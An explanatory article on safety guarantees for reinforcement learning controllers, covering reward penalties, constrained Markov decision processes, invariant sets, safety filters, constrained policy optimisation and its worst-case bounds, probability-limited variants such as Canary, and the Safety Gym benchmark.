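# Safety Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning Controllers: Constrained Training, Shields and Safety Filters

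## Learned controllers and the kinds of safety guarantee

A feedback controller is a device or program that measures what a machine is doing and uses the measurement to set the next command to its motors, brakes or valves. Cruise control regulates a car's speed this way, and an autopilot regulates an aircraft's attitude. Engineers have traditionally designed controllers from equations that describe the machine. In reinforcement learning, a computer develops the controller by trial and error. It tries commands, usually in simulation, scores the results, and adjusts the controller to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method has produced controllers for racing drones and four-legged robots. A high score does not prove that a controller is safe, so researchers in control theory and machine learning have developed several ways of attaching a guarantee to a learned controller, and these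 guarantees differ considerably in what they cover.

### How reinforcement learning trains a controller

A standard teaching example is the cart-pole. A cart runs on a short track and carries a pole on a hinge, and the task is to swing the pole upright and keep it there. The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment: here the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The *action* is the command, in this case a push to the left, a push to the right, or no push. A *policy* is the rule that turns the observed state into an action. It is the same thing as a feedback controller, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the meeting ground of the two fields. In symbols,

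$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at time step $k$, $u_k$ the action, $w_k$ a disturbance such as a gust of wind, $f$ the dynamics of the machine and $\pi$ the policy. The policy is nowadays usually a neural network, and training means changing the network's weights.

At every step the training program computes a *reward*, a number whose formula the designer has written. In the tutorial's version of the cart-pole the reward is highest when the pole stands upright and turns slowly and the cart is near the middle of the track. An *episode* is one run of the task, which here ends early if the cart leaves its bounds. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

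$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(x_k,u_k)\Big].$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything random: the starting state, the disturbances, and any random choices in the policy.

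The most common algorithms do all this without equations of motion. They run many episodes, use the results to estimate which small change to the weights would raise the average, make that change and repeat. Some actions have to be random, because otherwise the program would never discover better ones, but random actions can damage an expensive machine. Roboticists therefore tend to train in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the machine would move, and then transfer the finished policy to hardware. Schoellig and colleagues list the safety and stability guarantees of this kind of learning as "none intrinsic" in their table of method families.

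### Why a penalty in the reward proves nothing

A designer can discourage unsafe behaviour by subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens, but choosing the right penalty requires knowing beforehand how often that will be. Suppose that a delivery robot can take a short cut through a narrow doorway. The short cut earns 10 points more per episode than the long way round, but the robot hits the door frame once in 100 episodes. With a penalty of 500 points, the collisions reduce the average reward by 5 points per episode, so the best policy still takes the short cut. With a penalty of 2,000 points, they reduce it by 20, so the best policy takes the long way round.

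*Safe Value Functions* (2021) asks in general which penalties make the best policy for the penalised problem also solve the problem in which safety is a strict requirement. *CSPO* (2026) notes that with smooth penalties, such as the square of the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit, the two problems typically coincide exactly only as the penalty coefficient goes to infinity. Large coefficients, however, make the training signal noisier and can leave the policy far too cautious.

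Even a perfectly chosen penalty determines only how the best policy would behave. Training stops after finitely many episodes, and the resulting network approximates the best policy to an unknown degree. A crash that happens once in 100,000 runs may never have occurred during training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that the weight on a penalty changes the resulting controller's behaviour but does not guarantee that its actions will always be safe.

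Testing a policy after training provides only limited evidence that it is safe. If the policy completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. For 50 such trials, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives an exact bound of 5.8 per cent. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure, all under the conditions the machine will meet in use.

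### A separate budget for unsafe events

A *constrained Markov decision process* takes safety out of the reward and gives it an account of its own. A Markov decision process is the mathematical name for the set-up above: states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a *cost* $c$, a number that records unsafe events, and a limit $d$:

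$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k r(x_k,u_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k c(x_k,u_k)\Big] \le d.$$

There can be several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy is admissible only if it stays within every limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses this general form. The advantage over a penalty is that the limit $d$ has a concrete meaning. If the cost is 1 for each step a robot spends in a forbidden zone, and the designer leaves out the discount, $d$ is the highest average number of such steps per episode that the designer will accept.

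Keeping the discount makes the limit harder to interpret. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1 per cent as much as one at the start, so a policy can meet its limit by delaying accidents. The limit also applies to an average, so a policy can meet it despite some bad episodes if enough others are good. Schoellig and colleagues therefore class this as a relaxed form of safety, in contrast to the strict form that control engineers define using sets of states.

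### Safe for ever: invariant sets

Strict safety requires more than a clear distance at the current moment, because a robot's speed or heading may leave it unable to avoid an obstacle that is still some way off (Derajić, 2026, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*).

A car driving towards a wall at speed $v$, with brakes that can slow it by at most $a$, needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 20 metres per second, with $a = 5$ metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. A car 30 metres from the wall at this speed has not hit it yet but can no longer avoid it. The car can stop in time only from states with $D \ge v^2/2a$, where $D$ is the distance to the wall. From any of these states, the driver can brake fully and remain in the set. For example, after one second of full braking from 40 metres, the car is travelling at 15 metres per second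 and has 22.5 metres left, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop.

Such a set is *control invariant*, meaning that for every state in it, some available action keeps the system in it, so the system can stay there forever. A set is *forward invariant* under a particular policy if every run of that policy that starts in the set stays there. The braking set is control invariant whatever the policy. It is forward invariant under a policy that brakes in time, but not under one that holds the accelerator down. If no state in the set is a collision with the wall, forward invariance guarantees that every run starting in the set is safe.

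*Stability*, an older concern in control theory, is about returning to a target. An equilibrium is a state where the system remains if nothing disturbs it. The equilibrium is stable if the system stays close to it after a small displacement, and *asymptotically* stable if the system also converges back to it over time.

Neither safety nor stability implies the other. Suppose a drone should hover at a target point in a corridor, with one wall 1 metre to the left of the target and another 3 metres to the right. One controller multiplies any displacement from the target by 1.5 at each step, but halts the drone once it is 2 metres out on the right or 0.8 metres out on the left. The drone never touches a wall, but it never returns to the target, so it is safe and unstable. A second controller multiplies the displacement by −0.8, so the drone overshoots the target by a little less each time. This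 makes the target asymptotically stable, but a drone that starts 2 metres to the right hits the left wall on its way to a point 1.6 metres left of the target. The same controller is safe from any starting point in the corridor within 1.25 metres of the target. A proof of stability can therefore help establish safety too, provided that the region it covers fits between the walls.

### Four guarantees, and a policy that separates them

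A safety guarantee for a learned controller can limit the expected cost, limit the probability of failure, rule out a violation at any step, or ensure a return to the target state. A limit on expected cost can still allow some failures. Suppose a drone policy crashes in 1 flight out of 100, and the designer limits the expected undiscounted cost per flight to 0.05. A crash ends the flight and has a cost of 1, and nothing else has a cost. The expected cost is then 0.01 per flight, a fifth of the limit.

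| Guarantee | Condition | The policy that crashes in 1 flight out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost under a limit | average total cost per episode ≤ $d$ | meets it, with $d = 0.05$ |
| Probability of failure under a limit | chance of leaving the safe set during an episode ≤ $\delta$ | meets it if $\delta = 0.02$, fails if $\delta = 0.001$ |
| No violation at any step | the state stays in the safe set at all times, from every permitted start | fails |
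| Return to a target state | the distance to the target shrinks to zero from every permitted start | fails, since a crashed drone does not come back |

An operator with 1,000 flights a day would lose ten drones a day under a policy that stays well within its constraint. Limits on probability have a related weakness, because they apply to each episode and the risk accumulates over many. If each flight has a 1 per cent chance of crashing, the chance of at least one crash in 100 independent flights is 63 per cent.

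Limits on cost and limits on probability are related. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, with no discount, then the probability of any unsafe step in an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this inequality to show that a sufficiently tight cost limit implies a probability limit. The converse does not hold. Suppose one robot enters a forbidden zone in 1 episode out of 100 and stays for 100 steps, while another enters it for a single step in every episode. Both have an expected cost of 1, but the first robot's failure probability is 1 per cent and the second's is 100 per cent. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also set out both conditions and stress that they are not equivalent. They argue that for robots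 it is often more natural to limit a probability, such as the chance of a collision during an episode.

A guarantee of no violations at all is much stronger. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) require safety at every step of every run from every initial state of interest, and observe that policies from the predominant constrained-training methods generally have no formal assurance of meeting this requirement. When there are disturbances, such a guarantee normally assumes a bound on them, because no controller can keep a drone in a corridor against a gust of unlimited strength.

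Guarantees also differ in when they begin. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms designed to be safe once training has converged from those designed to be safe during training as well. The difference matters little for a policy that learns entirely in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, but on a real machine it may determine whether training can take place.

### Shaping the training or checking the actions

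Training-time methods change what the policy learns. Constrained policy optimisation, for example, searches for a better policy while keeping expected cost near its limit. After training, the network's commands go to the motors unchecked, so any guarantee must be about the network's own behaviour.

A *safety filter* is a component that checks each proposed action and changes it if it would endanger the system. In its commonest form the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step,

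$$u_k^\star = \arg\min_{u} \; \lVert u - u_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_k,u) \in S,$$

which means: of all the available actions that keep the next state in the control invariant set $S$, apply the one nearest to what the policy proposed. Return to the car, now 41 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, with a policy that proposes to hold its speed for the next tenth of a second. The car would then be at 39 metres and need 40, so the filter steps in, and the gentlest braking that keeps the car in the set turns out to be about 2.5 metres per second squared, half of what the brakes can do. At 60 metres the filter would have let the same proposal through untouched.

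An advantage of safety filters is that engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network. The safety argument concerns only $S$ and the filter, so it holds even if the policy is untrained. Filters differ mainly in how engineers represent $S$. A shield is a filter computed from a finite model and a formal rule. Many filters for machines that move continuously instead use a control barrier function, a formula whose value stays non-negative as long as the system is safe.

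The better approach depends on the task, and both have advocates in the literature. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) calls the guarantees of constrained training weaker and unsuited to highly safety-critical settings. Mestres and colleagues object that adding a filter to an unconstrained policy does not directly solve the problem of finding the best policy under the constraints. A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter has to alter, which makes it perform worse at the task. Performance then depends heavily on the filter's *permissiveness*, the share of safe behaviour that it leaves unaltered. The largest possible $S$ is the most permissive, but Schoellig and colleagues point out that the computation needed to find it on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables,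 so designers of complex machines often settle for a smaller set. The two approaches can also be combined, since according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), filters can operate during training as well as after it, so that the policy learns with the filter in place.

### What a proof has to assume

The braking set is safe only if the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. On a wet road that halves the braking power, a car at 20 metres per second needs 80 metres to stop, but a filter using the dry-road model would pass it as safe at 45 metres. Engineers can compute the set for the worst road they expect, but the filter will then intervene earlier than necessary on dry days. Some proofs assume the model is exact. The proof by Yun and colleagues assumes that the dynamics are known and have no randomness, and that the controller updates fast enough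 for nothing to go wrong between updates. Constrained training can often do without a written model, but it estimates the expected cost by averaging over the episodes it has seen. If those came from a simulator, the expected cost on the real machine may be different.

Most safety filters also assume perfect knowledge of the machine's state, including its position, but real machines seldom have it, as Rober, Jia and How (2026) note in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. In their experiments, a four-legged robot with a standard filter walked into an obstacle because its estimate of its own position had drifted. The usual correction is to tighten the safety condition by a *margin*. If the car's distance reading can be wrong by 5 metres, the filter subtracts 5 metres from the reading before checking whether the car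 is safe. Rober and colleagues write that in obstacle avoidance, as the error grows, some existing corrections start to allow collisions, while others become so cautious that the robot cannot choose which way to go around the obstacle.

Control invariance depends on *actuator power* because its definition counts only the control inputs that are available. From every state in the set, the real brakes, rotors or thrusters must be able to keep the system in the set without exceeding their limits. If a designer leaves those limits out, the filter may compute a correction that the hardware cannot deliver.

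The remaining assumption is that the *specification* is right, which mathematics can do little to establish. Someone has to list the hazards and turn each into a condition on measurable quantities. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) remarks that most filters assume the relevant hazards and constraints are already known, which limits them in the face of new objects or situations. For example, a filter that keeps a robot arm 30 centimetres from people can work exactly as specified and still let the arm tip a pan of hot oil off the stove. Constrained training has the same gap, because an accident the designer forgot to include in the cost function adds nothing to the cost.

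## Constrained policy optimisation on simulated robots

A constrained Markov decision process sets a limit on a policy's average cost but doesn't specify how to train a neural network to stay within that limit. Before 2017, the established method was primal-dual optimisation, which adjusted a penalty weight during training, and only the final policy could be expected to meet the limit. The intermediate policies matter too, because each one operates the robot to collect data for the next. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep all of them within or close to the limit. They presented it as the first general-purpose method that guarantees near-satisfaction of the constraints at every update, for any class of policy, including neural networks.

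### Estimating the cost of a policy that has not run yet

At each update the training program has data from the current policy $\pi$ and must judge a candidate $\pi'$ that has never run. CPO does this with the *advantage function*, which compares one action with the policy's usual behaviour:

$$A_c^{\pi}(x,u) = Q_c^{\pi}(x,u) - V_c^{\pi}(x).$$

Here $V_c^{\pi}(x)$ is the expected total discounted cost from state $x$ if the robot follows $\pi$, and $Q_c^{\pi}(x,u)$ is the expected total discounted cost if it first takes action $u$ and then follows $\pi$. Suppose a robot near a forbidden zone has an expected future cost of 2.0, and steering left first would lower this to 1.7. The cost advantage of steering left is then −0.3. The advantage function for rewards has the same form.

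If $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total discounted cost of a policy, an exact formula links the two policies:

$$J_c(\pi') = J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho^{\pi'},\,u\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(x,u)\big].$$

$\rho^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the candidate would visit, with later states counting for less. There is no data from this distribution, so CPO replaces it with $\rho^{\pi}$, the distribution of states that the current policy visited. The result is called a *surrogate*. The program can estimate it from recorded episodes by giving each recorded action more or less weight, according to how likely the candidate would be to choose it.

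The surrogate is accurate for very small policy changes but can be badly wrong for larger ones. For example, a robot's old policy might brake well before a forbidden zone. Coasting for one step then has a cost advantage near zero, because the calculation assumes that the old policy resumes on the next step and brakes. A candidate policy that coasts at every step therefore looks harmless in every recorded state, even though it drives the robot into the zone.

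CPO guards against this by keeping the candidate inside a *trust region* around the current policy, an idea it takes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a method for training without cost limits. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\Vert\pi)[x] = \sum_u \pi'(u|x)\,\log\frac{\pi'(u|x)}{\pi(u|x)},$$

which is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Its average over the visited states may not exceed a step size $\delta$. Achiam and colleagues used $\delta = 0.01$ and policies that add Gaussian noise to a command computed by the network. For a single motor with a fixed noise level, this lets the command shift by about 0.14 standard deviations of the noise, as a root-mean-square average over states.

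### One update, step by step

In principle, each update looks for the policy with the highest surrogate reward whose surrogate cost is at most $d$ and which lies inside the trust region. This problem is intractable for a large network, as *CSPO* notes, so the program solves a simplified version. It runs the current policy for a batch of 50,000 or 100,000 time steps and estimates four quantities from the data: the gradient $g$ of the reward, the gradient $b$ of the cost, a matrix $H$ that describes how the KL divergence curves, and the gap $z = J_c(\pi) - d$ between present cost and limit. It then looks for the change $\Delta$ in the network's weights that solves

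$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{T}\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad z + b^{T}\Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^{T}H\Delta \le \delta.$$

The reward and the cost have become linear functions and the trust region an ellipsoid, which the cost limit cuts with a flat plane.

A network with two weights illustrates how a cost limit changes the step. Let $H$ be the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.5$, so the step's length is at most 1. Raising either weight increases the reward equally ($g = (1,1)$), but raising the first also increases the cost ($b = (1,0)$). Without a cost limit, the best step is (0.71, 0.71). If the current cost is 0.6 below the limit, the best step is (0.6, 0.8), which uses the whole allowance and reduces the predicted reward gain from 1.41 to 1.40.

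Real policies have far more weights. The network for the four-legged robot in the experiments has about 4,500, so $H$ has some 20 million entries. The program therefore solves the *dual problem*, in which the unknowns are only the multipliers of the constraints: $\lambda$ for the trust region and $\nu$ for the cost. They determine the step,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,H^{-1}(g - \nu b).$$

With a single cost limit, both multipliers have closed-form solutions. The conjugate gradient method, an iterative technique, approximates the products with $H^{-1}$, so the program never inverts the matrix. In the example, $\lambda = 1.25$ and $\nu = 0.25$. The multiplier $\nu$ acts as a penalty coefficient. CPO computes it from scratch at every update, whereas primal-dual methods carry it over and correct it gradually.

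Because the linear formulas are approximate, the program then performs a *backtracking line search*. It uses the recorded data to check the proposed policy against the surrogate cost limit and the trust region, and shortens the step until the policy passes. This data comes from the old policy, so the new policy's actual cost is known only when it runs.

Sometimes no permitted step can meet the limit. If the cost in the example is 1.5 above the limit, a step of length 1 can lower it by at most 1. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a *recovery step* that reduces the cost as fast as the trust region permits,

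$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{T}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

again followed by a line search. Here that is the step (−1, 0), which leaves the cost 0.5 above the limit for the next update to deal with.

### What the worst-case bound permits

Achiam and colleagues proved that if a policy $\pi'$ solves the update problem exactly, before any linear approximation, then

$$J_c(\pi') \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \max_x \Big|\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(x,u)\big]\Big|.$$

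The number $\varepsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state.

The proof bounds the error from using the old policy's states. A KL divergence of $\delta$ means the action probabilities of the two policies differ by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ on average, measured as the largest difference over any set of actions. Different actions lead to different states, which in turn affect later states, so the distributions of visited states can differ by up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that amount in total. The excess in the bound is this total difference multiplied by $\varepsilon$, the most that any state can contribute, and by the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the exact formula.

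For typical settings the excess is enormous. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$,

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99\times 0.1}{0.01^2} \approx 140.$$

However, if the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The bound therefore excludes no policy, not even one that spends every step in the forbidden zone. The bound is even looser at $\gamma = 0.995$, the value used in the experiments. With the same $\varepsilon$, it permits an excess of about 563, while the largest possible total is 200.

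The theorem is still useful because it describes how the error behaves. The excess shrinks faster than the square root of $\delta$, because $\varepsilon$ also falls to zero as the new policy approaches the old one. A designer can therefore reduce this source of violations by taking smaller steps. The excess does not build up from one update to the next, because the bound starts from the limit $d$ each time, not from the previous policy's cost. The theorem also supports the existing practice in trust-region programs of averaging the KL divergence over states. Earlier bounds used its maximum over all states, which a program cannot measure from samples.

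Later papers address the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) points out that the corresponding bound on reward becomes infinitely loose as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even though the average reward per step stays finite, and derives bounds that avoid this. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) derives a bound for tasks that run indefinitely without discounting. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) adds cost limits to that setting and gives a CPO-like algorithm with a worst-case bound on how much the policy can violate them.

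### From the theorem to the program

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update with a much stronger guarantee: the reward never falls and every policy meets the limit, provided that the first one does. Instead of using a trust region, this update adds a penalty to the surrogate cost, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence and large enough to cover the worst-case error. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the coefficient is about 1,400. If the update did not lower the surrogate cost before the penalty, a policy whose cost is 1 below the limit could move by a KL divergence of only about $5\times10^{-7}$. This is about 20,000 times smaller than the usual 0.01 and makes training impractically slow. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which aims to limit the cost in individual states with high probability, faced the same difficulty and also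 used a trust region, a recovery step and a line search instead.

Each change that makes the method practical weakens the guarantee.

| Change | Reason | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed trust region replaces the charge on KL divergence | Longer steps | Exact compliance; the worst-case excess remains |
| Linear and quadratic formulas replace the surrogates and the KL divergence | Thousands of weights | The real cost may curve above the limit inside the region |
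| Sampled episodes and learned value networks replace exact averages | The exact averages are unknown | The bound leaves out estimation error |
| The conjugate gradient method replaces exact inversion of $H$ | Computing time | The step is only approximately the best one |
| A recovery step replaces the update when no step meets the limit | Training has to continue | The bound does not apply to that step |

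In experiments on the more complex robots, one setting of the advantage estimator made the algorithm greatly overestimate the size of the cost gradient and therefore take unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues tried three settings and chose one that discounts distant cost estimates more heavily.

The training method also includes a safety margin. A small additional network predicts the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the robot, and the program adds this probability to the cost. The cost therefore rises before the robot enters an unsafe state, and the limit applies to this larger total.

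### Circles, apples and bombs

The experiments used a simulated point mass, a four-legged "ant" with 8 motor commands, and a simple humanoid with 10. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for running round a circle of radius 10 or 15 units, but incurs a cost of 1 for every step more than 2.5 or 3 units to either side of the centre line. There are no walls, so crossing these limits has no physical effect. In the Gather task, the robot earns 10 points for each apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. The cost limit was 5 or 10 in Circle. In Gather, it was 0.1 for the point mass, or roughly one bomb in ten episodes, and 0.2 for the ant. The humanoid trained only on Circle.

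Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with trust region policy optimisation, which ignores the cost, and with primal-dual optimisation, using the same trust region and line search for the latter. They trained each method 5 times on the point-mass tasks and 10 times on the others. The unconstrained policies broke the limits, which confirms that reward and cost conflicted in these tasks. CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit on both point-mass tasks and close to it on the other three.

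Policies trained with primal-dual optimisation usually met the constraint by the end of training but overshot or undershot the limit along the way. On Ant-Circle, the constraint cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, at around update 350, and then rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust. On the point-mass tasks, an initial penalty weight of 1,000 kept the policy within the limit but sharply reduced its reward. Results with fixed penalties also depended heavily on the coefficient. On Ant-Circle, a coefficient of 1 produced policies with huge constraint costs, while a coefficient of 5 produced policies that never learned to collect any reward.

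In every task except Point-Gather, these cost curves include the predicted probability of danger as well as actual violations. In a separate comparison of actual violations alone, CPO was already close to the limit without the predicted probability, and adding it removed almost all of the remaining error. These results are good evidence that CPO controls average cost on five simulated tasks, and they are much better than one would expect from the bound. They provide little evidence about rare accidents, since a limit of 10 on Ant-Circle lets the robot spend at least ten steps per episode out of bounds.

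Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), reports that Safety Gym, a later and harder benchmark, revealed the limits of CPO. The thesis also compares constrained learning with the practice of nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers, who analyse hazards, derive safety requirements from them and verify the whole system. An explicit cost limit resembles one of those requirements, but Achiam calls this only a partial attempt to close the gap. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more mathematically structured than a common method with a learned penalty, but more complex to implement.

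### Projection instead of recovery

CPO's recovery step ignores the reward and reduces the cost until an update can meet the limit again. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that this can slow learning, and split the update in two. Their method first takes an ordinary trust-region step that improves the reward and ignores the cost, then moves the result to the nearest policy that meets the linearised cost limit. Such a policy exists whenever the cost gradient is not zero, so the method needs neither a recovery step nor a line search.

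In the two-weight example with a cost 1.5 above the limit, the reward step leads to (0.71, 0.71) and the projection moves this to (−1.5, 0.71). This single update brings the predicted cost back to the limit and lowers the predicted reward by 0.79. CPO's recovery step lowers the predicted reward by 1 and still leaves the cost too high. However, the combined reward and projection step is about 1.66 long, which takes it well outside the trust region, where the linear predictions are less reliable.

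If the current policy complies with the limit, Yang and colleagues obtain the same worst-case bound as CPO. If it exceeds the limit by $z$, then $\delta$ in the bound becomes $\delta + z^2/(2\,b^{T}H^{-1}b)$, so the bound loosens as the violation grows. In the example, this raises $\delta$ from 0.5 to 1.625 and the excess it allows by a factor of 1.8 for the same $\varepsilon$. The proof for complying policies assumes that the set of policies within the limit is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the real set may not be convex, and rely on small steps to make the linear approximation accurate enough.

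The projection method was tested on Circle and Gather with the point mass and the ant, and on two traffic simulations. In one simulation, the policy controls traffic lights and may keep a light red for at most 7 seconds at a time. In the other, it steers autonomous cars through a bottleneck and must not hold up human drivers for more than 10 seconds. Across these tasks, the method averaged 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15 per cent more reward than earlier methods. At equal reward, it had 66 times less violation than CPO on Point-Circle and 15 times less on Point-Gather.

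Part of that gap may come from the settings. All methods ran with $\delta = 10^{-4}$, a hundredth of the value in the original CPO experiments. The length of CPO's recovery step is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, so each step was a tenth as long as in those experiments, while $\delta$ does not limit the projection. Each method also had only five runs per task.

### Limiting the chance of a bad episode

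Because both methods limit only the average cost, recent variants keep CPO's update but change the quantity they limit. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a quantile from the extreme end of the cost distribution to the expected cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) places an upper limit $p$ directly on the probability that an episode's total cost $C$ exceeds $d$.

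The obvious way to do this with CPO is to assign a cost of 1 to each episode that exceeds $d$ and 0 to all others, and to limit the average to $p$. With $p = 0.02$, though, only about 2 episodes in 100 then carry any information about danger, and the estimated gradient is very noisy. Limiting the average of the worst 2 per cent of episodes, known as the conditional value at risk, has the same weakness. Tangri and Calliess instead use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a high value for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It implies that the probability limit holds whenever

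$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{p}-1}\;\le\; d.$$

For $p = 0.02$ the square root is exactly 7, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. With a limit of 150, a policy with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10 just qualifies. If costs followed a Gaussian distribution, about two standard deviations would be enough. In return for the larger margin, the estimate is steadier, because every episode that incurs any cost contributes to the mean and standard deviation. This advantage shrinks as fewer episodes incur a cost, and disappears once their share falls to $p$, here 2 per cent.

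CPO requires a constraint that is a sum of per-step costs, but the standard deviation depends on the average of $C^2$, which does not have that form. Tangri and Calliess write $C^2$ as such a sum by including the cost accumulated so far, $y$, in the state. Without discounting, a step with cost $c$ then contributes $c^2 + 2yc$. For example, three steps that cost 1 each contribute 1, 3 and 5, which sum to 9, the square of the total cost. Their method, Canary, then makes CPO-style updates with two limits, one on the Cantelli condition and one on the mean. If an update cannot meet the limit on the mean, Canary reduces the mean first. If only the Cantelli condition cannot be met, it reduces that violation while keeping the surrogate mean within its limit.

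They tested Canary on three simulated tasks with $p = 0.02$ and 30 training runs per method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot should run fast on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target among hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. They compared Canary with PPO, a standard method that ignores cost; CPO with the 0-or-1 cost; and two methods that limit the conditional value at risk, CPPO with a learned penalty and CVaR-CPO with a trust region. Each cell below gives the percentage of episodes over the cost limit in the second half of training, the percentage of runs that kept this figure to 2 per cent or less, and the average reward.

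| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 69.4 / 0 / 1321 | 51.2 / 0 / 69.0 | 30.8 / 0 / 1.0 |
| CPO, 0-or-1 cost | 3.0 / 0 / 203 | 6.0 / 0 / 12.1 | 4.1 / 7 / 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8 / 3 / 48 | 4.5 / 47 / 7.3 | 35.4 / 0 / 1.0 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8 / 0 / 123 | 1.5 / 87 / 6.4 | 2.0 / 53 / 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2 / 100 / 81 | 1.1 / 87 / 4.0 | 1.6 / 87 / 0.67 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, although CVaR-CPO had the same share of successful runs on PointGoal. Eight of Canary's 90 runs missed the target, and it earned less reward than CPO on every task, including 60 per cent less on EcoAnt.

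The theory does not fully explain these successes. Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case bound to the Cantelli condition, but the extended bound keeps the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, where $\gamma$ is now the discount on costs. The experiments did not discount costs, so $\gamma = 1$ and the bound is infinite. Every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal also ended with the Cantelli condition violated. The average cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, instead of the required 7, and most runs met the 2 per cent target only because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative. Some of that conservatism was necessary. A Gaussian distribution with the same means and standard deviations would put the chance of exceeding the limit on EcoAnt at around one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

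## Safety Gym: training with learned penalties

Until 2019, research groups tested constrained training on different tasks and scored it in different ways, which made their methods hard to compare. *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed a common set of tests, Safety Gym. Achiam had led the work on constrained policy optimisation (CPO) two years earlier. On Safety Gym, CPO exceeded its cost limit on virtually every task, while a simpler method, which adjusts a penalty during training, mostly kept to the limit.

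### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point slides on a flat floor, with one motor for turning and one for moving forwards and backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo is a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The three tasks are reaching a marked circle (Goal), pressing a highlighted button (Button) and pushing a box into a circle (Push). After each success a new target appears, and the episode continues until step 1,000.

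The hazards are forbidden circles on the floor, fragile vases, rigid pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. Each step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1, however many hazards the robot touches. Each combination of robot and task has two difficulty levels, the second with more hazards, which makes 18 environments. Nine more, for debugging, have no hazards. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of each episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a route.

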